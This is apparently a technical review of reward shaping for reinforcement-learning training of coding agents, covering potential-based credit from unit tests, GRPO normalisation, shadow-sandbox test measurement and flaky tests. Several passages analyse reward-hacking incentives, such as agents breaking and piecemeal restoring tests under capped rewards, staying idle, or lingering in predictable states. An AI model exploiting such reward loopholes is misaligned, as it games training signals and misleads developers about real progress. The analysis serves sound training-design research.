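|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 26.7% |

In many repositories the distortion would be smaller still, because a failed attempt usually leaves most of the old tests passing. In the task with 4 fail-to-pass and 200 pass-to-pass tests, scored by the plain pass fraction, leaving the repository untouched earns 0.25 × 200/204, or about 0.245. If a failed attempt typically ends with a pass fraction of 0.90, it earns 0.225, and a success rate of 2% is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The distortion is greatest when a failed attempt tends to leave the code unable to run.

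Hu and colleagues argue that any such distortion would show up in their results, since they evaluate every model by a strict pass-or-fail check. This is a fair test of the reward's overall effect, but it can't isolate the distortion, because partial credit may help on some tasks and encourage excessive caution on others, and the average could still rise. Hu and colleagues also fixed λ at 0.25 in every run without tuning it, so their experiments don't show how sensitive the results are to this weight.

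The point about deterministic policies applies less to real software issues. In TEV's synthetic tasks, the files that the agent receives fully determine the correct answer, so a good enough agent can be certain of success. A GitHub issue often doesn't fully specify what the hidden tests require, as in the benchmark task whose tests import a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue. Even a perfect programmer has to guess in such cases, and a policy that always makes the same guess will succeed on some of these tasks and fail on others. Adding partial credit to the objective can then change which policy is best.

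### Strict shaping has no effect on whole-rollout comparisons

If a developer gives each rollout a single total reward, with zero terminal potential and γ = 1, that total is R − λΦ(s₀). GRPO and RLOO remove the constant λΦ(s₀), so the advantages are exactly those of the all-pass reward. A group in which every rollout fails still contributes nothing to training, and the developer has run the tests after every edit for no benefit. If the developer keeps the final potential, such a group does contribute, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay unchanged.

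Hu and colleagues ran eight rollouts with the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and eight with the trained one on each of 12 versions of a data-warehouse task. All 192 rollouts scored 0 on the final check, so all 24 groups of eight would have been useless under a pass-or-fail reward. The final potentials differed within every group, with rollouts ending at levels such as 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. In one group that they plot, a rollout reached a potential of 1 but never submitted.

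A potential built from unit tests would work less well on many tasks. If a task has only one fail-to-pass test, as DeepChem's does, every failed rollout that breaks no passing tests ends with the same potential, so keeping the final value adds no information.

### With returns from each step, the potential acts as a baseline

Training can instead credit each action with the return from its own step onwards. Strict shaping then changes that credit, because the return from step t becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) and the potential varies between steps. The updates are still the same on average.

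To see why, consider how a policy-gradient method works. For each action, it computes the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the action becomes more likely, and multiplies this direction by the return that followed. In symbols, the contribution of one step is

∇log π(aₜ) × Gₜ,

where π(aₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Shaping adds −Φ(sₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ) to this. Averaged over the actions that the policy might have chosen, the addition is

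−Φ(sₜ) × Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = −Φ(sₜ) × ∇Σ π(a) = −Φ(sₜ) × ∇1 = 0.

The sum runs over all possible actions a, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so its gradient is zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the chosen action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies this rule to potential-based rewards for language models, with γ = 1 and a terminal value of zero. The rule also holds when the tests are hidden, because Φ(sₜ) is fixed before the agent acts.

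Strict shaping does change the variance of the updates, meaning how much they fluctuate from one batch of rollouts to the next. Suppose half of all rollouts reach turn 20 with Φ = 0.9 and go on to succeed 90% of the time, while the other half have Φ = 0.1 and succeed 10% of the time. The return from turn 20 then has a variance of 0.25. Subtracting Φ reduces this to 0.09, because Φ accounts for most of the difference between the two halves. The remaining variance mostly reflects what the agent did after turn 20.

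A potential that doesn't predict success increases the variance. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time whether Φ is 0.9 or 0.5, and both values are equally common, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.13. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design, makes the same distinction between potentials that track the return and those that only add noise. The pass fraction should predict success well when an agent writes a package piece by piece, but poorly when 200 of 204 tests pass from the start and success depends on the other four.

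If the agent never solves a task, every original return is zero, so the shaped return from each step is −Φ(sₜ). These returns are not zero, but their expected effect on the policy is, and in any one batch they push the agent in random directions. Strict shaping, in this form of training, therefore can't teach an agent to make partial progress on a task that it never completes.

Keeping the final potential removes the problem, but it also removes the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. In a failed rollout, the return from step t becomes λ[Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₜ)], which is the agent's progress from that step to the end, scaled by λ. Hu and colleagues train on returns of this kind. *SWE-MILE* also keeps the potential at submission, but it credits each action mainly with the change in potential from that action.

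### Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight

If the final potential stays in the reward, a small λ seems a natural precaution, since it keeps partial credit small beside the all-pass reward. Under GRPO this doesn't work in groups where every rollout fails. The rewards in such a group are λΦ₁, λΦ₂ and so on, where Φᵢ is now the final potential of rollout i. Their standard deviation is λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the potentials. The advantage is therefore

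Aᵢ = λ(Φᵢ − mean of Φ) / (λσ + ε) ≈ (Φᵢ − mean of Φ) / σ,

where ε is GRPO's tiny constant. The weight λ appears above and below the line and nearly cancels, whereas RLOO's advantages shrink in proportion to λ.

Take four failed rollouts that end with potentials of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The best of them gets the following advantage:

| λ | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.033 |
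| 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.0013 |

For comparison, the only successful rollout in a group of four gets an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO with the all-pass reward. A failed rollout that passes slightly more tests than the others thus gets about four fifths of that advantage. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the advantage in the table would halve only if λ fell to about 0.000014.

When a group contains a success, the weight λ keeps that success dominant. Suppose λ = 0.25, one rollout solves the task, and the others end with test-pass fractions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. GRPO's advantages are then 1.71, −0.35, −0.55 and −0.80. The potential only separates the failures, which would all have received −0.58 under the all-pass reward.

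The cancellation is most troubling with the plain pass fraction on a large test suite. Suppose an agent fails all four attempts at the task with 204 tests. In one attempt it edits nothing and 200 tests still pass, while in each of the others it tries a fix and breaks one of those tests. The potentials differ by only 1/204, but GRPO gives the attempt with no edits an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, however small λ is. RLOO with λ = 0.25 gives the attempt with no edits an advantage of about 0.0012. Groups like this are most common on the tasks the agent finds hardest, so GRPO would teach it not to attempt hard problems. Filtering out groups with identical rewards doesn't prevent this, because a difference of one test makes the rewards unequal.

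Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation directly with a different kind of potential. Agents had to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and predict what they would observe after each action. Wang scored the predictions between 0 and 1 and rewarded the change in score from one step to the next. These rewards could total at most λ over a rollout. With λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend across the tenfold range. They could exceed the values in the table above because the software pooled up to 200 steps before dividing. At the end of training, the agents completed 1%, 0% and 1% of their tasks, because they had learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly.

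When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the prediction reward. This is good evidence that the division made a small added reward dominant. It is weaker evidence about test-based potentials, because predicting observations has little to do with completing the task. An agent can raise its prediction reward by doing nothing of interest, whereas one that raises its pass fraction has usually done something useful. Hu and colleagues accept that λ cancels in groups where every rollout fails, and argue that this is safe in their case only because their potential measures true progress towards the solution. The pass fraction measures progress less well, as the idle agent shows.

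It is not entirely clear how far the cancellation applies to TEV's own training. Hu and colleagues' general formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation, but in describing the training recipe they mention only subtracting the group's mean return at the same turn. If the training only subtracts the mean, the weight of 0.25 keeps its intended effect.

Two other recent papers use the potential-based form without claiming that it guarantees policy invariance. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, includes the invariance proof with its condition of a zero terminal potential. It presents the proof as an argument for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole system, partly because the training applies GRPO's normalisation. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential of a state from the average return of the rollouts that pass through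 that state. It adds the standardised differences in potential to the advantage and states that this does not give policy invariance.

*SWE-MILE* avoids the cancellation by computing the RLOO advantage from the all-pass reward alone, then adding the credit for each step without dividing by any group statistic. When every rollout in a group fails, the RLOO part is zero and only the step credits remain. They keep the size that the developer chose, whether or not the rest of the group made progress.

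## Measuring tests during a rollout and crediting single actions

To credit an edit with its own change in Φ, a training system needs the hidden test results from before and after that edit. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the project and the software it needs. *SWE-MILE* runs the hidden tests in a second sandbox while the agent keeps working in the first. If the tests ran in the agent's sandbox, the agent would have to wait after every edit and might find the hidden test files.

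### Running the hidden tests in a second sandbox

Each rollout starts with two identical sandboxes, a primary one for the agent and a "shadow" one for the tests. The measurement has five steps:

1. Before and after each action in the primary sandbox, the system computes a hash of the repository, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. If the two hashes differ, the action joins a queue together with the repository state it produced. If they match, the previous test results carry over and the change in Φ is 0.
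3. The shadow sandbox takes the actions from the queue and repeats them in their original order.
4. After each repeated action, the system runs the hidden tests there and records which ones pass.
5. When the rollout ends, the system waits for any remaining test runs, computes Φ after each edit and takes the differences.

The hash detects every edit, including those the agent makes with a shell command or a Python script instead of the editing tool. It also picks up files that don't affect the tests, such as a scratch script saved in the repository. The agent's instructions are to keep such files in a temporary directory outside the repository.

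For issue fixing, the measurement adds little delay. Across 9,600 training rollouts, the shadow sandbox ran the tests about four times per rollout. Each time, repeating the action took 1.79 seconds on average and running the tests took 7.31 seconds, adding about 36 seconds of work per rollout. Nearly all of this overlapped with the agent's work, since the model took 5.60 seconds to write each turn. At the end of a rollout, the system waited only 2.07 more seconds for the shadow sandbox to finish. The extra work also needs no GPUs, because *SWE-MILE* runs both sandboxes on the training machines' CPUs and memory, which are otherwise mostly idle.

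Writing whole repositories is far more expensive to measure:

| | Issue fixing | Whole repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per rollout | 47 | 112 |
| Test runs per rollout | 4.0 | 26.5 |
| Time per test run | 7.31 s | 308.77 s |
| Total test time per rollout | 29 s | about 8,200 s |

The tests take over two hours per rollout, more than four times as long as the agent's own work, which averages 1,762 seconds. *SWE-MILE* therefore gives each rollout four shadow sandboxes, which test different intermediate versions in parallel. Even with four sandboxes, testing takes at least 2,050 seconds on average, so the tests may continue after the agent has finished, while other rollouts in the same batch are still running. The system waits for the results only before it updates the model. All tests had finished by the time the agent did in 35% of rollouts, and by the end of the batch in 96%.

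The system also groups consecutive edits that change the same files. It runs the tests once after the last edit in the group and divides the change in Φ equally among the edits. This saves about three test runs per rollout, or a tenth of the total, but makes the credit less precise. If one edit makes six tests pass and the next only adds a comment to the same file, each gets credit for three tests.

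The intermediate results also help set the reward for issue-fixing rollouts that hit the turn or context limit with every test passing. SWE-Master gave all such rollouts half the reward. *SWE-MILE* gives them t\*/n, where t\* is the turn on which the tests first all passed and n is the number of turns in the rollout. An agent that solves the task on turn 80 of 200 and never submits earns 0.4. This penalizes the 120 wasted turns, but an agent that needs until turn 160 to find the solution earns 0.8. Submitting a correct solution earns 1 at any point, so the higher reward for slower solutions matters only until the agent learns to submit.

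### Whether the replay matches the original

The measurement relies on the same edits producing the same state whenever they are repeated from the same starting point. *SWE-MILE* argues that this usually holds for software projects, because a sandbox excludes the remote services and changing web pages that make other environments unpredictable. The assumption is safe for edits to source files, but less so for commands that install software, download data or generate files.

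The hash check doesn't detect changes outside the repository. If the agent installs a missing package there, the repository's hash stays the same, so the shadow sandbox would never repeat the installation. If the agent then writes code that imports the package, tests in the shadow sandbox would fail with an import error, and Φ would fall even though the edit works in the primary sandbox.

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a task in which part of the progress was stored in a database outside the repository. They saved the machine partway through and had new agents try to finish the task. Agents that started from a full copy of the machine succeeded in four of five attempts. Those that received only the saved code changes failed all five, as did those that started from scratch. On another task, where all the progress was in files, restoring the code changes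 or replaying the commands was enough in four out of four attempts. Graviet works for Daytona, whose sandboxes they used, and they designed the database task to bring out the difference between copying the machine and restoring only the code. The experiment therefore shows that replaying edits can fail badly, but not how often this happens on ordinary issues.

Saving the state of the machine avoids the replay. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the entire file system after every turn, including installed packages, but stores only what has changed since the previous turn. It forbids background processes, so nothing that matters exists only in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that without such a rule, restoring only the files can leave them inconsistent with programs that are still running. It reports that saving a file system with common tools takes 10 to 100 milliseconds,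 and saving a complete virtual machine takes 0.2 to 2 seconds. Since the replay for issue fixing takes only 1.79 seconds, the main benefit of saving the state would be accuracy.

The best choice also depends on the final grading, because Φ should match the result the agent would get if it submitted now. SWE-Master grades a patch on a fresh copy of the repository, so packages the agent installed don't affect the grade and the intermediate measurement should ignore them too. SWE-MILE runs its final tests in the primary sandbox, where those packages are still installed, so the intermediate measurement should include them.

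Randomness can also make a replay differ from the original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, needed reliable replays for a different way of assigning credit. They ran the correct solution to each candidate task three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped the task if the results differed. This removed 6.8% of candidates from one collection of training tasks and 9.4% from another. They also froze the available package versions and recorded the responses to web requests. These checks cannot catch randomness in the agent's own commands, such as a script that generates data without a fixed seed.

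To measure the effect of imperfect replay, Li and colleagues replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from another run. With 5% of steps affected, the trained model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 36.2% to 35.6%, and with 10% it fell to 34.8%. A model trained without their method reached 33.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but small random errors don't seem to ruin training. Systematic errors could be worse, because averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove them. For example, if the shadow sandbox always lacks the same package, every rollout that needs it receives the same wrong penalty.

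### How much credit each action receives

Let rₜ be the weighted change in Φ from step t. The credit for that step in *SWE-MILE* is

Cₜ = rₜ + 0.2 × (0.9rₜ₊₁ + 0.9²rₜ₊₂ + 0.9³rₜ₊₃ + …).

An action receives full credit for its own change and a small share of the credit for each later change. That share shrinks by a tenth with each step of distance. Later changes are included because an edit usually depends on earlier searching and reading. The system adds Cₜ to the rollout's RLOO advantage.

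It also subtracts 0.25 for a malformed tool call, while a correct one gets no reward. Rewarding correct calls can harm training. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent with small rewards for well-formed and valid tool calls, added directly to the reward for the final patch. After 100 training steps, the share of tasks on which the agent submitted anything had fallen from 47.6% to 1.4%.

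Take the earlier agent that finds a bug on turn 5, fixes it on turn 12 and breaks an unrelated function on turn 30. Suppose that the task has 4 fail-to-pass and 200 pass-to-pass tests, that the edit on turn 12 fixes all four, and that the edit on turn 30 breaks one of the others. *SWE-MILE* trains with 16 rollouts per task. If two of the other 15 succeed, the failed rollout has an RLOO advantage of −0.133, and the credit from the tests changes it as follows:

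| Turn | Action | Credit from tests | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reads the file with the bug | +0.019 | −0.114 |
| 11 | Lists an irrelevant directory | +0.035 | −0.098 |
| 12 | Fixes all four tests | +0.199 | +0.066 |
| 30 | Breaks an unrelated test | −0.021 | −0.154 |

Training now makes the correct fix more likely, even though the rollout failed. But the directory listing gets almost twice as much credit as reading the right file, only because it came later. Credit depends on the number of steps between an action and a change in Φ, regardless of whether the action caused the change. The separate potential for finding relevant files partly corrects this by adding as much as 0.05 when the agent first reads the file.

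The step credit has less influence when success is common. If half the group succeeds, a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.533, and even the complete fix ends up at about −0.33. The credit can therefore turn a negative advantage into a positive one mainly on tasks where few rollouts succeed. In groups where every rollout fails, the credit alone would determine the advantage, but for issue fixing *SWE-MILE* discards those groups before computing advantages, along with groups in which every rollout succeeds. For whole repositories, it keeps a group if its rollouts pass different numbers of tests, unless all the pass rates are close to zero or to 100%.

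The step credit also has no baseline. A fix worth 0.05 earns 0.05 whether the other rollouts found it easily or not at all. Zheng and colleagues instead compare the change in potential with the average change from other actions in the same state. Their test environments, a simulated household and a simulated online shop, often produce the same observation in several rollouts. Two coding agents rarely have identical repositories after a few edits, so there would be few actions to compare.

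### Breaking tests for a while

Suppose an edit lowers the weighted potential by x, and another edit restores it ten steps later. The credit for the first edit is

−x + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰x ≈ −0.93x.

An undiscounted return would add up all the later changes in full, giving −x + x = 0. The contrast depends very little on how quickly the agent makes the repair:

| Repair | Credit for the breaking edit in *SWE-MILE* | Undiscounted return |
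|---|---|---|
| On the next step | −0.82x | 0 |
| After 10 steps | −0.93x | 0 |
| After 50 steps | −0.999x | 0 |
| Never | −x | −x |

The repair earns +x under the step-credit rule, so training encourages the agent to fix what it has broken. But training also discourages the original break almost as strongly as if the damage had been permanent. With an undiscounted return, the average penalty for a break is x times the probability that the damage remains, or 0.1x if the agent repairs 90% of such breaks within the rollout. Under the rule in *SWE-MILE*, the average penalty at the same repair rate is about 0.94x when repairs come ten steps after the break.

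This matters for refactoring because an agent that changes the arguments of a widely used function will break tests until it has updated the code that calls the function. In the earlier 20-test example, the refactoring lowered the potential in *SWE-MILE* by 0.256, or by 0.051 after weighting. A quick patch that avoids the refactoring would have an advantage of roughly that size, even if the refactoring made the rest of the task easier.

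In issue fixing, the penalty reduces how strongly training reinforces a successful refactoring, but rarely enough to discourage it. With the weight of 0.2, breaking every pass-to-pass test lowers the edit's total by 0.12, or by about 0.11 if the agent repairs the tests ten steps later. In a group of 16 rollouts, a successful one has an advantage of at least 0.133 if two or more others fail, so the breaking edit's total stays positive. If only one other rollout fails, the advantage is 0.067 and the total can become negative.

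There are also good reasons for a penalty. An agent can often restructure code without breaking any tests between steps. The editing tool in *SWE-MILE* can apply one patch to several files at once, so renaming a function everywhere takes a single action and the tests never run on a half-finished version. The agent can also add a new function beside the old one, move the calls over one by one, and delete the old function last. Working this way leaves the project usable if the rollout hits its limit, and it makes mistakes easier to trace because when a test fails after a small edit, that edit is usually the cause.

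The local rule also reduces noise. An undiscounted return includes everything that happens later, so a sound refactoring on turn 20 would be penalized for an unrelated mistake on turn 60. Under the local rule, that mistake has almost no effect on the credit for turn 20. *SWE-MILE*'s experiments don't show whether the reduction in noise is worth the bias against temporary breakage, because they compare its rule with a version that ignores later changes entirely, but not with the full return.

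Li and colleagues avoid the problem by judging an action by the final result. They select up to four steps per rollout, favouring edits and steps where the model was uncertain. For each step, the system restores the earlier state and has the model choose a different action and continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is its final all-pass reward minus that of the alternative. A refactoring therefore gets +1 if it ends in success and the alternative fails, no matter how many tests it broke along the way.

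This takes much more compute than running tests. In the main comparison, training on 24,000 rollouts took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for GRPO without the extra attempts. A single comparison of two continuations is also noisy because luck affects both. If both attempts fail, the difference is zero, so the method gives the selected steps no signal on tasks that the agent can never solve.

### Capped changes in the number of passing tests

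For whole repositories, *SWE-MILE* limits each step's counted change to between −6 and +3 tests. An agent that breaks more than six tests in one step and repairs them gradually can therefore gain more reward than it lost, and the net gain grows with the number of tests broken.

Suppose one edit breaks 30 tests and each of the next ten edits restores three. The break counts as −6 and the repairs as +30, so the sum is +24 instead of 0. At 0.1 per test, the agent gains a reward of 2.4 without improving the repository. The sum depends on how many steps the repair takes. Restoring all 30 tests at once gives −6 + 3 = −3, and restoring them in two large steps gives 0. With three or more steps that each restore at least three tests, the sum is positive.

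Under an ordinary undiscounted return, the breaking edit would receive the full +2.4, so training would encourage it. The step credit in *SWE-MILE* gives a different result:

| Step | Counted change | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the break | 0 | +0.21 |
| Breaks 30 tests | −6 | −0.25 |
| First repair | +3 | +0.63 |
| Last repair | +3 | +0.30 |

The breaking edit gets −0.6 for its own change and about +0.35 from the ten repairs, so training still discourages it. This holds however many tests the edit breaks, because even an endless series of capped repairs would add at most 0.2 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.54, where 9 is the sum 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …. The margin is small, though. If the weight on later changes were 0.23 instead of 0.2, breaking about a hundred tests and restoring them three at a time would give the breaking edit positive credit.

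The protection also covers only the breaking edit. The step just before that edit gets +0.21, so training would encourage whatever the agent did to prepare for the break, such as opening the file it was about to delete. Merging test runs prevents some of these cycles, because the system measures only the end result when the agent removes and rewrites code in a single file without changing any other file in between.

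All of this follows from the formulas. *SWE-MILE* doesn't report an agent that learned to break and rebuild its code for reward.

### Snapshots when the agent runs its own tests

Xu and colleagues' method, CodeLift, measures progress whenever the agent runs a recognized test command, such as Python's pytest. They reason that an agent probably has a possible solution when it tests its code. CodeLift saves the agent's accumulated changes as a patch and runs the hidden tests on it, which takes an average of 2.35 extra evaluations per rollout. The results of the agent's own tests don't affect the reward.

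These snapshots divide the rollout into slices. A new slice begins only if the set of passing hidden tests has changed, even if the overall score is the same. Every action in a slice then receives the advantage

S(slice's last state) − mean final score of the other rollouts,

where S is a weighted share of passing tests that gives no weight to tests that every sampled final patch passes. The credit therefore depends on how good the code is at the end of the slice, and not on how much it has improved since the previous one. Because the system doesn't add up these levels over the rollout, an agent can't collect more by lingering in a good state, as it could when each turn paid the level of Φ.

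Xu and colleagues describe two rollouts that show how snapshots change the credit each action gets. In the first, the agent had to make NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, recognize version numbers such as 10.0.1. It made a small correction to the pattern that reads version numbers, and all eight tests passed. Later it rewrote the whole pattern and broke five of the tests. The other rollouts had a mean final score of 6/7, or 0.857. If credit were based only on the final patch, both the correction and the rewrite would get −0.524. With snapshots, the correction gets +0.143 and the rewrite still gets −0.524.

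The step credit in *SWE-MILE* would have changed much less here, because it adds at most 0.2 for the test results of a complete fix. If six of the other seven rollouts succeeded, as the mean of 6/7 suggests, the all-pass advantage would be −0.857 and the correct edit would still have an advantage of about −0.66. CodeLift measures intermediate and final patches on the same scale, so its corrections can be as large as the final reward.

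The second rollout shows the risk of such large corrections. The agent had to make aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, reject a type of data transfer that an old version of HTTP doesn't support. The original code passed 65 of 66 tests. The agent added the right version check but forgot to import a name it used, and the number of passing tests fell to 63. It then added the import, and all 66 tests passed.

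The broken version scored 0 because the tests it still passed had no weight. The mean for the other rollouts was again 6/7, so every action in that slice received −0.857, including the version check that remained in the successful solution. Only the last slice, which added the missing import, received +0.143. Credit based on the final patch alone would have given +0.143 to the actions in both slices.

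Under the rule in *SWE-MILE*, the version check might even have gained a little credit. If the target test still failed after this first edit and the edit broke two of the 65 pass-to-pass tests, its own weighted change is −0.023, and adding the import is worth +0.223. If the import came on the next step, the first edit would receive −0.023 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.223 = +0.017. The credit stays positive if the agent adds the import within six steps. The small share of later changes does little for a refactoring that only restores what it broke, but it is enough here because the repair also completes the task.

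CodeLift takes snapshots only when the agent runs a test command, so an agent can break tests during a refactoring without penalty if it repairs them before the next test command. The aiohttp agent was penalized because it tested its work while the import was missing. If it had noticed the mistake by reading the code, the whole rollout would have formed one slice with an advantage of +0.143. Such training could discourage agents from testing unfinished work, even though testing is often the quickest way to find a missing import. *SWE-MILE* doesn't create this incentive, because it measures every change to the repository whether or not the agent runs tests.

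Snapshots changed the advantage from zero or negative to positive in 23.4% of the intermediate slices that Xu and colleagues analysed, as with NumPy, and from positive to negative in 23.9%, as with aiohttp. They don't report how many of the newly penalized slices contained code that the agent kept in a successful solution.

Intermediate slices also seem to be rare. The analysis covers 1,047 of them from 210 training batches. With 64 issues per batch and eight rollouts per issue, those batches would contain about 107,500 rollouts, so if the count is complete, at most about 1% of them had an intermediate slice. In the rest, the agent either never ran its own tests or ran them at points where the hidden test results gave no reason to divide the rollout.

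## Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. If it fails by chance after an edit, the measured potential drops as if the edit had caused a regression, and if it passes after the next edit, that edit gets credit for a repair it didn't make.

### Causes and measured rates

Timing is a common cause of flaky tests. For example, a test might start a background task, wait one second and check the result, so it fails whenever the task takes longer. Other tests fail when run out of order because they need a file or setting that an earlier test leaves behind. Tests can also interfere with each other by writing to the same temporary file or using the same network port. A test that contacts an outside server fails when the server is slow or unavailable. An overloaded machine makes timing failures more likely and can make the whole test run exceed its time limit.

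Tests written by coding agents seem more prone to some of these problems. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports a search of open-source projects for code patterns that can make tests flaky. The prevalence of random or otherwise unpredictable values was 5.2% in agents' tests and 3.1% in people's, and that of file access was 4.4% and 3.5%. Waiting for background tasks was slightly more common in people's tests. These figures are for risky patterns, not confirmed flaky tests.

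In datasets for training agents, a few percent of tasks are typically unstable. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) ran each of 33,049 candidate tasks three times and removed the 970 (2.9%) whose test results changed. In *Scaling Agentic RL*, Prime Intellect reports running the reference fix for each R2E-Gym task and retrying failures up to ten times. It dropped 56 of 4,578 tasks (1.2%), mostly because of tests for the web libraries aiohttp and tornado that depend on timing or the network. Some of these tests may fail every time in a sandbox, so not all 56 tasks are necessarily flaky.

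The rate of flakiness also depends on which solutions one tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports flaky tests in 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, based on repeated runs of many solutions. For four of those 34 problems, the tests gave consistent results on the reference solution, so checking only reference solutions would have missed the flakiness.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a low rate of flaky results in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. They reran 1,929 saved evaluations of a self-improving coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent results over three runs, both on the same task. Three more runs with a quarter of a processor core instead of four cores changed the majority result only for those two.

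Overload has caused much more trouble in large training runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit that found at least one sandbox-caused failure in about 16% of sampled early rollouts. Nearly full disks contributed to timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of rollouts. Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine settings. Part of that gap may come from the agent's own work running out of time or memory, not from flaky grading. *SWE-MILE*'s extra test runs use the training machines' spare processors, so they could cause some of the overload that makes tests unreliable.

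### The size of the noise

Write the measured potential as

Φ̂(s) = Φ(s) + ε,

where Φ(s) is the pass fraction when no test fails by chance and ε is the error in one measurement. Take the task with 4 fail-to-pass and 200 pass-to-pass tests, and suppose that four of the pass-to-pass tests each fail 10% of the time, independently. One such test adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance of the number of passing tests, so the four add 0.36. The change between two measurements has twice that variance, 0.72, and a standard deviation of 0.85 tests. Divided by 204, this is 0.0042, close to the 0.0049 that one test is worth. Two measurements of unchanged code give different pass fractions 48% of the time.

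The four tests might also fail together, for example because they use the same server. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) studies such joint failures among 810 flaky tests from 22 Java projects, using 10,000 runs of each project's test suite. If the four tests always pass or fail together, the noise in the pass fraction doubles, but false regressions become rarer:

| | Independent failures | Joint failures |
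|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the change in pass fraction | 0.0042 | 0.0083 |
| Test runs with at least one false regression | 34% | 10% |
| Correct solutions that the all-pass reward scores 0 | 34% | 10% |

The 34% is 1 − 0.9⁴. A penalty for any regression, like the fixed 0.1 in *SWE-MILE*, is therefore applied wrongly in about a third of test runs. The all-pass reward rejects correct solutions equally often, so the problem isn't specific to shaping. A false failure in the final result also has a larger effect. It lowers the rollout's RLOO advantage by 1, while a false regression in an intermediate run carries a weighted penalty of 0.0205 in *SWE-MILE*.

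Relative to the value of a fix, *SWE-MILE*'s potential is less noisy than the plain pass fraction, although its fixed penalty makes it look more fragile. If tests fail independently, the change between two measurements of its test potential has a standard deviation of about 0.069, or 28% of the 0.25 that one fix is worth. For the plain pass fraction, the standard deviation is 85% of the value of a fix.

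Flaky tests affect different groups of rollouts under different rewards. If eight rollouts all solve the example task, the all-pass reward scores all eight correctly only 3% of the time, so training usually penalizes some correct solutions. If all eight end with the same wrong code, the all-pass reward gives them all 0 and the flakiness does no harm, but a reward that keeps the final pass fraction gives them different scores 97% of the time. GRPO then scales these chance differences up to full-sized advantages, whereas RLOO leaves them tiny.

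CodeLift can also turn a chance failure into a large score difference. Xu and colleagues group final patches that pass the same tests, then weight each group of tests by the share of patch groups that fail it. Suppose all eight rollouts fail the four fail-to-pass tests, and one also fails a pass-to-pass test by chance. Both of the resulting patch groups fail the fail-to-pass tests and one also fails the flaky test, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The rollout with the chance failure scores 0 and the other seven score 1/3, although all eight patches may be identical. Their plain pass fractions would have differed by 1/204. A chance failure in an intermediate snapshot can also start a new slice where the agent made no real progress or mistake.

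### False fixes

Dataset builders usually find the fail-to-pass tests by running the test suite before and after the reference fix. A flaky test that happens to fail in the first run and pass in the second is wrongly labeled fail-to-pass. For a test that fails 10% of the time, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The mislabeled test passes 90% of the time on the original code, so almost any first edit will seem to fix it. In a task with four genuine fail-to-pass tests and one false one, that edit raises *SWE-MILE*'s test potential by 0.18 on average, before weighting.

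If the builders repeat the comparison three times and require the same result each time, the chance of a wrong label falls from 9% to 0.07%. Prime Intellect also runs the tests on the original repository several times and drops any task that passes without an edit. This catches a task whose only fail-to-pass test is mislabeled, but not a task that also has four genuine fail-to-pass tests.

The same error can occur within a rollout. For whole repositories, *SWE-MILE* counts the passing tests at the start, so a test that fails by chance in that first run can earn the agent 0.1 at its next edit.

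### When the errors cancel

Suppose that the probability of each chance failure depends only on the current state. The average measured potential, Φ̄(s) = E[Φ̂(s)], is then a fixed number for each state, so it is itself a potential. In the example it is 0.002 lower than Φ, because on average 0.4 of the 204 tests fail by chance. With a terminal potential of zero, the invariance proof applies to Φ̄, so the best policy stays the same in expectation. This holds even if an edit makes some tests more or less flaky, because Φ̄ can differ from state to state.

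Storing each measurement and reusing it for the next step makes the intermediate errors cancel in every rollout, not just on average. A changing potential also requires this reuse. With fresh measurements before and after each of four edits, the errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.0083 in the total reward. Reusing measurements leaves only the first and last errors and reduces the standard deviation to 0.0042. A terminal potential of zero removes the last error. The first error occurs before the agent acts, so it can't favour any policy.

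*SWE-MILE* reuses its measurements in this way, but it can still credit individual edits wrongly. If a false regression appears at one edit and disappears at another ten steps later, the first edit loses about 0.019 and the second gains 0.0205. Over many rollouts these errors mostly average out, because most harmless edits are as likely to coincide with a chance recovery as with a chance failure.

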